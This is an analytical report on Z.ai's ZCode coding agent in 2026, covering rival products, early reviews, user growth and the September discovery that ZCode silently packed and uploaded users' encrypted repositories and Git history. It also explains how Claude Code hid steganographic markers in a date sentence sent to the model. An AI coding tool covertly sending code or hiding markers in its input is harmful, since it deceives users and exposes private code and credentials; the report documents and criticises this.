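| Claude Code | Terminal, desktop app, editors | Claude | Subagents | Web, phone | Closed |
| Codex | Terminal, desktop app, editors, web | OpenAI's; others in the terminal version | Cloud tasks | Web, phone, Slack | Terminal version published |
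| Cursor (Grok Build) | Editor, terminal, web, phone | Grok, Composer, OpenAI's, Claude, Gemini, open-weight models | Cloud agents, many at once | Web, phone, Slack, GitHub | Editor closed |
| GitHub Copilot | Editors, terminal, GitHub's website | Several companies' | Agent on GitHub's servers | GitHub's website | Partly published |
| Antigravity | Desktop editor | Gemini, Claude | Several agents at once | – | Closed |

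ZCode's support for other companies' models was more useful than it looks in the table because the app was free, whereas Cursor offered Claude at list price only on plans that cost at least $30.

Cloud work was one of ZCode's weaker points at launch. Its agent ran on the user's computer, which had to stay on, whereas Codex could continue a job on OpenAI's servers after the developer closed the laptop. Amplifying lists a remote or cloud workspace among ZCode's features by November, so Z.ai had at least begun to close this gap. By then ZCode's main model was GLM-5.4, and the app also had voice input and Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project that let several agents edit it without overwriting each other's changes.

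### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code had the best result in the June test, and its specialized subagents were one reason Copes kept ZCode only as a second tool. However, it had no free tier, was not officially available in China, and had limits that subscribers could not calculate in advance. By November, Max subscribers also had a separate weekly limit for Fable, Anthropic's most capable model family.

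Even so, Claude Code was already earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, according to Amplifying. That is about ten times the rate of Z.ai's entire open platform and API business in the first half of the year. Amplifying also says Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers, although not all of them use Claude Code.

Codex was harder for ZCode to undercut, because OpenAI offered it free, for $8 or for $20. It could also review code automatically and take instructions through the workplace chat app Slack. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's terminal version, so users can check what it sends to the company. ZCode's users could not easily check their app this way, which mattered in September, when they learned that it had been uploading their code.

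Amplifying reports that Codex has more than 5 million weekly users. Its terminal version had 10.3 million weekly downloads from npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript software, compared with 9.4 million for Claude Code. Automated systems download the same program repeatedly, so download counts are a better measure of relative popularity than of the number of users.

The two were just as close after new models came out in the summer. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code 与 Codex*, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 67. Codex led by 69 to 60 per cent on software engineering tasks and by 88 to 85 per cent on terminal tasks. Claude Code must have scored about 12 points higher on questions about existing code for the totals to match, assuming the index weighted its three parts equally. Developers who mostly inherit other people's projects might therefore prefer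 Claude Code, while those who mostly build new features might prefer Codex.

Codex subscribers had less control over which model they used. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from their plans on 14 October, less than six months after listing it among its latest models in its May price list. Developers who had tailored their instructions to GPT-5.5 had to switch models or pay for it by the token. Z.ai also replaces the models in its subscription, but outside providers can keep running GLM-5.2.

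### GitHub Copilot and Antigravity

Copilot had about 20 million users, by far the most of the products with published figures. It also had the cheapest plan that covered several companies' models. It has an advantage for people who still write much of their code themselves, because its paid plans include unlimited completions, which suggest the next few lines as the developer types. ZCode has no traditional editor and does not compete for this kind of work.

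Copilot is weaker as a cheap way to run agents. Before GitHub started charging by usage on 1 June, customers asked whether the included amounts would last through long agent runs. GitHub responded by raising the monthly use included in the $10 plan from $10 to $15 and in the $39 plan from $39 to $70, and by adding the $100 plan. But it guarantees only the original amounts and can change the rest as its costs change. This suggests that $10 of use was not enough for many people who ran agents, and ZCode's larger allowance should appeal most to them.

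Antigravity offered Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude in one editor, so its subscribers could use Claude without a separate account. A subscriber to Ultra, the top plan, complained in the Google forum post *Ultra Plan = Free Plan* that the Claude allowance was too small to develop anything, and that spending $200 directly on Anthropic's API would be better value. The Gemini allowance was larger, but the subscriber did not think Gemini could build a website with several pages. Another user reported in *Issue with Ultra Plan Limits and Claude Usage in Antigravity* that they got about one more Claude command than on the free plan and were frequently interrupted.

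Two complaints are poor evidence of what most users think, since people rarely write to a support forum when a product works. But ZCode handled the problem they describe better by December, because subscribers can use Z.ai's credit formula to estimate how long an allowance will last.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

Cursor changed more than any other rival during these months. It had been an independent company that sold access to other companies' models, so it depended on its competitors. Amplifying reports that Cursor at one point accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. After Claude Code became a serious competitor, Cursor began a push in January 2026 to build more of its own models.

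That required computing power, which SpaceX had. In April, Cursor and SpaceX agreed to train models together, and SpaceX got the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to continue the partnership. SpaceX chose to buy Cursor on 16 June, days after its own stock market debut, and completed the all-share purchase on 14 August. Z.ai was still short of computing power, whereas Cursor told customers that SpaceX's computers would let it offer more capable models at lower cost.

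Cursor was also growing quickly, and its annual revenue rate doubled between February and June to about $4 billion. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites SpaceX's accounts, which show that Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September, or about $4.6 billion a year. Cursor said in June that 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 were customers. Public code on GitHub also shows heavy use, with Amplifying counting about 376,000 changes credited to Cursor in one week of October.

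Large companies had reasons besides Cursor's models to choose it over ZCode. Cursor guarantees that neither it nor its model suppliers train on a customer's code in privacy mode, which is on by default for enterprise teams. From 2 September, customers could also have Cursor's agents run commands on machines inside their own networks, though the model might still run elsewhere.

Cursor nearly lost one of its main suppliers because of the purchase. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply new ones in the meantime (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost in May, so relations between the two companies were already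 poor before the purchase.

This gave ZCode a small possible opening among Cursor users who relied on OpenAI's models. It was small because those users could have kept using the models in Cursor with their own keys at standard prices, which is also the only way to use them in ZCode. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the November deadline pass and ended the break on 2 December by announcing a new agreement with SpaceX. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models' output.

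By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build (on 1 December Beijing time, 30 November in the United States). The name is confusing because it already belonged to another coding agent, a terminal program that xAI had launched for its subscribers in *Introducing Grok Build*. xAI, an AI company that SpaceX has since absorbed, later published the program's source code.

Both products are now called Grok Build and run on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The terminal program looks the same but gained models from Anthropic and Google, so the code that xAI published earlier may no longer match the program people use. From 7 December, users had to address the agent as @Build instead of @Cursor in Slack and on GitHub.

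SpaceX also rewrote the window in which developers manage their agents. 凤凰网 reports that the new window responds three times as fast and can handle dozens or hundreds of agents at once. Agents can open desktop programs to check whether a change worked. Such a check would have caught the kind of error that ZCode's agent could have missed in its untested board game.

The new terminal program can import settings from Claude Code and continue conversations started in Claude Code or Codex. ZCode's import copies only project instructions, as far as Copes describes it, so SpaceX did more to make switching easy. By December, Claude Code users looking for a cheaper agent could move their unfinished work to Grok Build for $8 a month, less than half the price of ZCode's cheapest plan.

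## July to mid-September 2026: reception and reported growth

The first press reports on ZCode focused mostly on its low price and Z.ai's rivalry with Anthropic. Shen wrote that Z.ai was positioning itself as a champion of open-weight models while Anthropic's recent moves frustrated developers. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's head of global operations, wrote on X that the company had built ZCode by "standing on the shoulders of an incredible open developer community". But developers noticed that Z.ai did not publish ZCode's own source code at launch.

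### First reactions

Programmers discussed the launch at length on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *ZCode – Harness for GLM-5.2*. Some were surprised that Z.ai gave away its model but kept the harness closed, even though the Chinese company Xiaomi had published the code of its agent, MiMo Code. One commenter would not trust a closed-source Chinese program with full access to a computer. Others replied that American agents require the same trust, and several said they run every agent in a container or virtual machine, whoever made it. Commenters also thought ZCode looked almost identical to Codex.

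Opinions of ZCode's reliability differed sharply. One user reported that about four prompts in five failed with the message "write EPIPE", which usually means that a program tried to send data over a connection that had already closed. Another had used it for a few weeks and called it "a real workhorse".

A study later that month suggests that such failures were not universal. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 questions about developer tools to three agents, one of which was GLM-5.2 in ZCode. They collected 1,860 responses on 25 July, about 620 from each agent, with no runtime failures. They would have noticed if four in five prompts were still failing. But their questions asked for recommendations, which strains a connection less than hours of coding, and Z.ai had had more than three weeks to fix the fault.

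Developers also disagreed about speed. dsebastien's *ZCode*, a page of personal notes summarizing the Hacker News reactions, calls the app sluggish, but Copes found it fast. The model may have caused some of the slowness. A commenter who ran GLM-5.2 in OpenCode, on Z.ai's servers, found that Claude Opus 4.8 finished the same tasks about twice as fast on average.

Much of the praise was for GLM-5.2 rather than the app. One reviewer on ZCode's Product Hunt page compared the experience to using Claude Opus, but had used GLM-5.2 in OpenCode and another agent. dsebastien called the harness "the least interesting part" of a story about a strong model at a low price.

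### Two longer reviews

Joshi (2026) compared the products in six categories in *ZCode vs Claude Code: The better coding agent in 2026*, a review for the software vendor Composio. Joshi rated ZCode better on price, cost per task and design, Claude Code better on models and extensions, and the two equal on security. Joshi had used both desktop apps and found Anthropic's buggy, while ZCode's file manager, Git panel and browser preview worked as expected.

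Joshi still recommended Claude Code as the main harness. GLM-5.2 was weaker on bugs that span several files, and it couldn't view screenshots of the web pages it built. Joshi would use ZCode for a game or a personal website, and would run GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code for simple, high-volume work. Someone who followed this advice at work would pay Z.ai but not need ZCode.

Joshi also estimated that GLM-5.2 costs about a quarter as much as Opus 4.8 per finished task. The estimate relies partly on a test by the company Braintrust, in which looking up facts from Python's standard library cost $0.02 per question with GLM and $0.09 with Opus. The comparison is less relevant to coding agents, which mostly re-read cached text.

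Joshi judged security a tie from the companies' published terms, without examining what the app sent. ZCode's terms covered text, files and code that users submitted "through conversation", and Z.ai disclosed in them that it would record users' conversations.

Copes tested ZCode with GLM-5.3, at the model's lowest reasoning setting, on the repository of a website with more than 1,700 posts. Copes asked the agent to read the latest post and suggest up to four improvements. It found dead links, a long section without a table of contents and a time zone inconsistency. Copes considered this useful work and thought $18 a month was reasonable for a second opinion. But the task was only to make suggestions, so it did not test the long, independent jobs that Z.ai had designed the app for. Copes also advised checking the rules on sending clients' code to Z.ai before using ZCode on it.

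### Small allowances and sold-out plans

Complaints about the Coding Plan were more specific than those about the app. Joshi estimated that each "prompt" in Z.ai's allowance covered roughly 15 to 20 model calls, and warned that the triple rate at peak hours could make a plan feel only a third as large as advertised.

On Hacker News, one subscriber to the cheapest plan reported using about 17 million GLM-5.2 tokens before hitting the weekly limit and being locked out for four days. If those tokens had the same mix as the forty-call job in earlier sections, they would be enough for about nine such jobs. The free trial included 15 million GLM-5.2 tokens over five days, almost as much as this subscriber got in a paid week.

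That much use every week would be worth about $23 a month at API prices, slightly more than the $18 fee, whereas Z.ai valued the allowance at 15 to 30 times the fee. The subscriber did not say which kinds of tokens they had counted. If they left out cached tokens, that would explain part of the gap. By contrast, a commenter who had bought a year of the top plan for a few hundred dollars said they had never reached a limit.

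In August, Z.ai said that better caching in ZCode had stretched the Coding Plan's allowance by about 30 per cent and nearly doubled overall use, according to a Chinese news report, Securities Times' *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付* (2026). The second figure may include July's 50 per cent bonus, since 1.3 times 1.5 is 1.95. The report gives no baseline for either number, so subscribers could not tell how much further their allowance would go in ZCode than in Claude Code.

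Other developers could not buy the plan. Two Hacker News commenters said it was often or always sold out, and sales did not reopen until 31 July. Z.ai also put more than 50,000 additional Chinese-made chips into service to meet demand, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API user base nears 7 million* (2026). During ZCode's first month, some people could have finished the five-day trial and then been unable to subscribe, which was a serious problem for a strategy that depends on turning free users into paying ones.

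### The hidden code in Claude Code

ZCode's launch coincided with a scandal over Claude Code, its best-known rival. On 30 June, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 reported that Claude Code had been secretly marking some users' requests since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*, the user found the code while trying to restore a disabled remote-control feature. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the web developer Thereallo (2026) analysed the code in a later version.

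The code ran only if the user had told Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's. In that case it checked three things:

1. whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi;
2. whether the address belonged to a list of domains, which included Chinese companies and resellers of Claude;
3. whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab or service, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu".

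Claude Code hid the results in a sentence at the start of the conversation, "Today's date is 2026-06-30." A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The other two checks determined which of four nearly identical characters was used as the apostrophe. The three checks gave eight possible combinations, which a server could read but a user would almost certainly overlook. Hiding a message in something that looks normal is called steganography. Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of domains and names, and the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the checks.

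Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the finding on X. He called the code "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorized resellers and distillation, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code for some time. The team approved its removal on 1 July, the day ZCode launched, and promised to finish removing it in the next day's release.

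Anthropic did have a problem with resellers. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that they sold $100-a-month subscriptions for as little as $12. But Thereallo pointed out that a determined offender could defeat the check by changing the computer's time zone or the server's name, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups. Thereallo did not consider the code malicious, but argued that hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

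The check could also have marked requests from Z.ai's own customers. The list included "bigmodel", the name of Z.ai's service for mainland China, so customers would have triggered the check if they ran GLM in Claude Code through an address containing that word. But those requests went to Z.ai's servers, and Anthropic could have seen the mark only if someone forwarded them to Claude. Resellers do this, and a company that collects Claude's answers to train its own model might too.

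### Did the affair send users to ZCode?

ChinAI, a newsletter that follows Chinese writing on AI, reported in *Claude Code's Future in China?* that the affair dominated the country's technology media. *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026) reported that a security platform run by China's industry ministry issued an alert about recent versions of Claude Code on 8 July, and that the government urged developers to stop using them. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* named ZCode as one of four Chinese tools that stood to gain, and cited analysts who expected developers to move to domestic products more quickly.

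That was a forecast, and the best-documented move benefited Alibaba rather than Z.ai. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July and told them to use its own coding tool, Qoder. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which in June had accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. ByteDance and Tencent, which own the other two tools on The Next Web's list, could also keep their staff on their own products.

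Nobody has published figures on how many ZCode users came from Claude Code. Caijing's *智谱ZCode"偷传代码"风波* (2026) describes a founder who switched to Z.ai's GLM in August from DeepSeek, rather than from an Anthropic product, because of GLM's performance and price. AI wrote 80 per cent of the code at the founder's small technology company.

Outside China, the affair gave developers less reason to choose ZCode. Claude Code never ran the check for people who connected to Anthropic in the usual way. Anyone who left Claude Code because they could not see what a closed-source program was doing would have had the same objection to ZCode. The affair probably helped Z.ai get attention in China, but there is no good evidence that it caused much of ZCode's growth.

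### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and trained it further on long engineering tasks, some equivalent to several days of work. Research agents built many of these tasks, and another agent checked that each was solvable.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 50 per cent higher than GLM-5.2 on its internal test, Z.ai Code Bench (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). GLM-5.3 solved 34.5 per cent of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting. If the claim refers to that setting, GLM-5.2 solved about 23 per cent, and the gain was between 11 and 12 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 solved more than either model, at 39.5 per cent.

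Copes also lists scores on benchmarks from outside the company, where the gains varied widely.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | about sixfold |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | 45% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 20% |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 9% |

GLM-5.3 also seemed to need fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.8. At the "high" setting, it solved 31.4 per cent of Z.ai's tasks with about 50,000 output tokens per task, while Opus solved 29.5 per cent with about 120,000. At list prices, that output costs $0.22 per task with GLM-5.3 and $3 with Opus. Including input costs would narrow the gap, and Z.ai designed the test. In Snowflake's trial, GLM-5.2 had used about twice as many tokens as an Opus model, so if the new result holds for other work, Z.ai had fixed one of the main weaknesses in its claim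 to be cheap.

With GLM-5.3, users could no longer turn reasoning off, so even a small edit used some of their allowance for it. Z.ai also replaced the MIT license with its own, which requires model-hosting companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review. Z.ai waited until two weeks after the launch to publish the weights because the model had become unusually good at finding security flaws. Z.ai and security teams had used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

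The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released on 26 August, may have mattered more for ZCode than the main GLM-5.3 model. It can read images, so ZCode's agent could now open a web page it had built and inspect the result, an ability Joshi had found lacking in July. The main model improved every harness that could run it, including Claude Code, so it gave developers a better reason to pay Z.ai but not much reason to change apps.

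### One million users, then two

Z.ai announced on 11 August that ZCode had passed one million users, six weeks after the worldwide launch. By mid-September the number had doubled, according to a research note from the Chinese broker Soochow Securities that Caijing cites.

ZCode had existed since late 2025, so it already had some users on 1 July. Counting from zero on that date, it gained an average of about 24,000 users a day up to the announcement and 29,000 a day over the following five weeks. Growth was therefore somewhat slower at first and sped up more than these averages suggest. It continued after July's subscriber bonus ended and Z.ai raised its prices. Penetration pricing should bring fast growth like this, although the app and the trial were still free.

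The reports do not define a "user". The number could mean any of the following:

- **Downloads** would count someone with two computers twice, and include people who never opened the app.
- **Registered accounts** would include everyone who tried ZCode once. The free trial also gave people a reason to open several accounts.
- **Active users** would count people who had used it in a recent period, such as a week or a month.
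- **Paying users** would be the most useful number for judging the strategy, but the reports would probably have said so if Z.ai had a million of them.

ZCode's two totals seem most likely to count registered accounts, since Z.ai counts its API customers that way. TechNode reported nearly 7 million registered API users in August, about 2 million more than in early July. People who signed in to try ZCode may account for a good part of that increase. Amplifying's figure of more than 5 million for Codex counts weekly users, so it can't be compared with either of ZCode's totals.

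Existing customers may also make up a sizable share of the first million users. Z.ai had over 242,000 paying developers at the end of 2025, and Coding Plan subscribers among them could claim July's bonus just by switching to ZCode. Those who switched would raise the user count without bringing Z.ai any new subscription fees.

Even if a large share of ZCode's users had paid, they would have added little to Z.ai's income at first. If 23.5 per cent of a million users paid, the same share as at GitHub Copilot, and all chose the $18-a-month plan, they would bring in about $51 million a year. Z.ai's annual revenue rate had already reached $1 billion in July, according to *The big domestic model has entered a new era*, a Chinese investor news item from Zhitongcaijing. ZCode had been promoted worldwide for at most a month by then, so it cannot explain much of that total.

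But Z.ai acquired these users cheaply. At the earlier estimate of $3.50 for the GLM-5.2 part of a fully used trial, a million trials would cost it about $3.5 million. To judge whether the strategy was working, an investor would need to know how many trial users subscribed, how many of those were new to Z.ai and how long they stayed. Amplifying, which collects such data on coding agents, lists no sourced business figures for ZCode and counts only 359 public pull requests from it.

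## September 2026: the uploads of users' code and Z.ai's response

On 18 September 2026, when ZCode had about two million users, a developer who writes as ferstar published evidence that the app was packing up entire projects and trying to upload them without asking. Ferstar was a paying customer and had recommended ZCode in a chat group the evening before. Z.ai apologized the day the evidence was published and was still announcing remedies ten days later.

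### From prompt to cloud storage

ferstar was clearing space on a laptop and noticed that ZCode's data folder had grown past 700 MB. ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, describes finding a 313 MB encrypted file in a subfolder called "checkpoints". A status file beside it showed that ZCode had scanned a commercial project, left out downloaded libraries and packed the remaining 345 MB. It had then tried to upload the result 564 times and failed every time.

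The logs did not give a destination, so ferstar took the installed program apart and reconstructed the process:

1. When ZCode starts, it loads a component that takes snapshots of the open project. The component needs a valid login but does not check the user's settings.
2. It takes a snapshot before every prompt. A second trigger is an update task for Repo Wiki, a feature that writes a guide to a project's code.
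3. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with temporary credentials for Alibaba Cloud's storage service, a size limit and an encryption key.
4. ZCode compresses the project into one file and encrypts it.
5. It sends the file straight to Alibaba's storage, which notifies Z.ai that the file has arrived.
6. If the upload fails, the file stays on the computer and ZCode tries again later.

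*ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key*, Tokenstead's summary of the post, reports 62 snapshots in one session's logs. Later snapshots may have contained only changes, rather than full copies of the project, since ZCode had labelled the 313 MB file a "baseline".

ZCode encrypted the archive with a newly generated key, then encrypted that key with a public key from Z.ai's server. Only the matching private key, which never left Z.ai, could decrypt the archive's key, so neither ferstar nor the app could open the archive on ferstar's own disk. ferstar tried every private key on the computer, and none worked.

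ferstar concluded that the arrangement had a single purpose, "making sure the server can read your code whenever it wants". It does establish that Z.ai could read whatever arrived. It does not establish that anyone did, and the design has a possible innocent explanation. A server that writes a guide to some code has to read the code, and the extra lock would have kept Alibaba from reading it too. The design makes less sense for restoring earlier versions of a project, which Z.ai later gave as another purpose. The app could not have restored anything from these files unless Z.ai's server unlocked them and sent them back.

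### What was in a snapshot

ZCode kept an unencrypted list of each snapshot's contents, so ferstar could see what was inside without opening it. One list had 42,411 files.

| Contents | Size | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of large files managed through Git | 196.1 MB | 56.8% |
| Git's stored versions of the project | 102.2 MB | 29.6% |
| Git's log of local operations | 0.6 MB | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | 46.2 MB | 13.4% |

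Git's records made up 86.6 per cent of the data. The four parts add up to 345 MB, the size of the commercial project whose upload had failed, so the list almost certainly describes that project.

The history is probably the most sensitive part. Git keeps old versions of a file even after a developer deletes it, so a password saved by mistake two years ago and removed the next day is still there. The history also contains abandoned features, the names of unpublished branches and the addresses of internal servers. An agent fixing a bug seldom needs any of this.

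### What left the computer and what stayed

ferstar's commercial project never reached Z.ai. The router's connection records and traffic logs confirmed that the data had not left the local network, according to 虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), an article from the Chinese edition of InfoQ. The file was probably too large. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, also reports that the upload failed, although the summary line on the same page wrongly says that it succeeded.

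The server did accept a much smaller snapshot, according to the snapshot's status file. It came from a public repository of 538 files and took up about 15 KB after compression and encryption. This proves that the upload system was working, but ferstar's own evidence includes no confirmed upload of private code.

Other users found more uploads. The maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project, found snapshot files from 12 workspaces, according to Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026). The server had confirmed ten uploads but not those of two encrypted files totalling 177 MiB. Another blogger, Feng Ruohang, reported at least three uploads. It is unclear from these accounts whether the repositories were private, but nothing in ferstar's reconstruction suggests that ZCode treated private projects differently. If a size limit caused the failures, small projects were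 more likely to reach Z.ai than large ones.

### Two settings that did not stop it

ZCode packed the user's project and tried to upload it even when the user had turned off the two settings that looked as if they would prevent this. "Optimize Experience" controlled only whether Z.ai had permission to train models on the user's data, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled only whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it.

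A complaint on Z.ai's GitHub feedback page said that Alibaba's storage had accepted uploads with the indexing setting off. This may not be independent confirmation, because ferstar filed a complaint there on the same day.

Deleting the archive did not help either, because ZCode made a new one within about half an hour. The failure count rose to 565. ferstar solved the problem by locking the folder so that no program could write to it.

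ZCode's privacy policy did not mention snapshots of whole projects, so reviewers such as Joshi, who judged its security from the published terms, could not have known about them.

### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai replied at 17:44 on 18 September in a user group on the chat app Feishu. It attributed the uploads to "code repository indexing", a feature used for Repo Wiki and for restoring earlier points in a session and earlier versions of a project. Z.ai generates the wiki pages on its own servers, and said generating one could trigger an upload of the repository. The feature had been on by default in the period after its launch, which affected "some users".

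Z.ai said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as a page was ready, and that it had already fixed the problem. Three days later it added that it had kept none of the code and never used it to train models. DoNews' *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (2026) contains the full statement.

In its reply, Z.ai confirmed ferstar's main finding, that ZCode had uploaded repositories by default. But the reply did not fit all the evidence. According to Repo Wiki's documentation, users have to click "Generate wiki", whereas the snapshot component ran before every prompt. Z.ai's promise to delete the data once the page was ready also doesn't explain when it deleted data from users who never generated one.

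Z.ai's explanation also did not account for most of the data. According to the documentation, the model that writes the wiki never receives Git's folders. If so, those folders, which made up 86.6 per cent of ferstar's snapshot, were useless for Repo Wiki. Z.ai could have wanted the Git history for restoring earlier versions, but the user's computer already had a complete copy. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) pointed out that Z.ai had not explained why it included the history, exactly which files it took, what triggered a snapshot or whether its servers could decrypt one.

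Z.ai's denial about training is consistent with the app's settings, where permission for training was off by default. But only the company's internal records could confirm that it followed those settings.

### Version 3.14.0

Z.ai released version 3.14.0 on 19 September, a day after it had called the problem fixed. ferstar also reverse-engineered this version and found that it still made checkpoints on the user's computer, but no longer had the code that requested credentials, encrypted snapshots and uploaded them. The address on Z.ai's server that had issued the credentials now returned an error. This probably protected people who had not updated, because older versions needed those credentials to upload snapshots.

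The strongest evidence that the uploads stopped is ferstar's check, because anyone with the app can repeat it. 虎嗅网 reported ferstar's results on 20 September, the day before Novaknown wrote that no independent retest existed.

A claim that the uploads continued after Z.ai's apology seems to come from a mistake about timing. Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a Chinese office software company, said it had detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. Caijing describes a similar report as coming after the apology, but Z.ai did not apologize until that evening. Chengming's observation shows that ZCode was still uploading on the morning ferstar's post appeared, which is consistent with a fix later that day.

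### What the two assessments establish

Z.ai invited two outside organizations to check its work: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese cybersecurity company. Z.ai published short versions of their findings on 21 September.

The Academy found no data in "zcode-prod", the Alibaba storage bucket that ZCode had used. NSFOCUS found that Z.ai had deleted the bucket itself, so the Academy had probably checked earlier. Both organizations concluded that version 3.14.0 could no longer make and upload snapshots, as did ferstar, who did not work for Z.ai.

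The findings about the bucket answer a narrower question than the one customers were asking. Suppose that Z.ai had received a company's code on 1 September, copied it to another server and deleted the original on 20 September. The Academy and NSFOCUS would have reported exactly what they did. There is no evidence that Z.ai made such copies, but an empty bucket cannot rule them out. That would take other records:

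- logs of who or what had read each file;
- the history of when Z.ai's systems used the private key;
- the contents of any backups;
- a list of the other systems that received the data.

The published findings mention none of these, and they do not show whether Z.ai had destroyed uploads immediately, as it stated. If the objects that NSFOCUS reported as deleted included users' snapshots, some had survived longer than Z.ai said. The wording alone does not show whether they did, because the bucket may have held other data.

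Deleting the bucket gave customers some protection against future leaks, but it also removed the most direct record of whose code Z.ai had held and for how long, unless Z.ai or Alibaba kept logs elsewhere. As of 20 September, Z.ai had not said publicly how many repositories it had received, how many were private, which versions of ZCode had sent them or when the uploads began.

Z.ai promised to release a full assessment report, according to *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026). Even a thorough report on version 3.14.0 would go out of date quickly, because any release can change what an app sends. Releasebot lists version 4.1.2 on 1 December, with new features for controlling a browser and working on remote projects.

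### Source code without its history

Z.ai published ZCode's source code on GitHub on 21 September, addressing one of the complaints developers had made at the July launch. ferstar confirmed that the published code did not include the upload code. But the repository had only two commits (saved changes), so it did not show how ZCode had developed.

Companies often publish a program without its commit history, because old commits can contain passwords and internal details. ZCode had been collecting the same kinds of information from its customers' projects. The missing history would have shown when Z.ai added the uploads and perhaps why. Anyone who kept an old copy of the app can still take it apart, as ferstar did, and recover some of this information.

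Developers told the Chinese press that Z.ai also kept a closed version of ZCode. Caijing reported that the open version lacked the closed one's discounts and free tokens, so subscribers who wanted them had to use an app whose code was still private. Publishing the open version's code gives these users little assurance about the closed one unless outsiders can confirm that Z.ai builds both from the same code.

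### No-retention terms

On the evening of 20 September, Z.ai announced that its model platform would stop storing the content of model calls and would use customers' prompts only to produce replies. The terms exclude services that must store data temporarily, such as batch processing and file management, and Z.ai may keep data for 30 days or more where the law requires it. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap*, calls the no-storage policy an option, so customers may have to ask for it.

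These terms would not have prevented the uploads. They apply to the text that a user sends to the model, and the snapshots went separately to Alibaba's storage. But they do address the worry about training, because Z.ai cannot train on calls if it does not store their content.

### Compensation in tokens

Z.ai first compensated users on 18 September by resetting everyone's weekly allowance once. On 28 September, it gave paying customers four more weekly resets and four resets of the five-hour limit, all valid for a month, according to National Business Daily's *智谱ZCode再公布新补偿方案* (2026). Former subscribers who came back within a month received the same resets.

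The four weekly resets nearly doubled a month's use for a Lite subscriber who used up every allowance, a benefit worth about $17 at the plan's price, but gave nothing to subscribers who never reached the limits. Some individual developers had asked for refunds instead.

Z.ai also offered free tokens to everyone from 28 September to 7 October. It made 100,000 packs of 100 million tokens available each day, or a million packs in total for about two million users. Each pack held four times as many tokens as the original free trial, enough for about 51 of the forty-call example jobs from earlier sections. With perfect caching, a pack was worth about $31 at GLM-5.2's prices but only about $3 at GLM-5.3-Flash's.

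The offer probably cost Z.ai less than these prices imply. It ran through China's National Day holiday, when many offices close and Z.ai's servers likely had spare capacity. It also worked as a promotion, because people could benefit only by continuing to use Z.ai's products. Z.ai wrote in the announcement that "trust cannot be reset with one click" and promised that nothing would leave a user's computer unless the user started an action that required it.

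This was Z.ai's second apology to developers that year. In February, after releasing GLM-5, it had apologized for unclear Coding Plan rules and for how it handled upgrades for existing subscribers, and offered some of them refunds.

### Bans and legal letters

TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered its security overhaul complete by 24 September. Many of the customers who had complained disagreed. Nearly 400 developers had joined chat groups to pursue claims against the company, according to 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026). That is about one in 5,000 of ZCode's reported users, but the number whose code Z.ai received could be far higher or lower than 400.

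One business customer, quoted under the name Zhang Nan, said ZCode had uploaded code and server credentials from nine private repositories and four products already in use. He said he did not accept Z.ai's remedies. His company preserved evidence with its lawyers, wrote to Z.ai and was considering a lawsuit.

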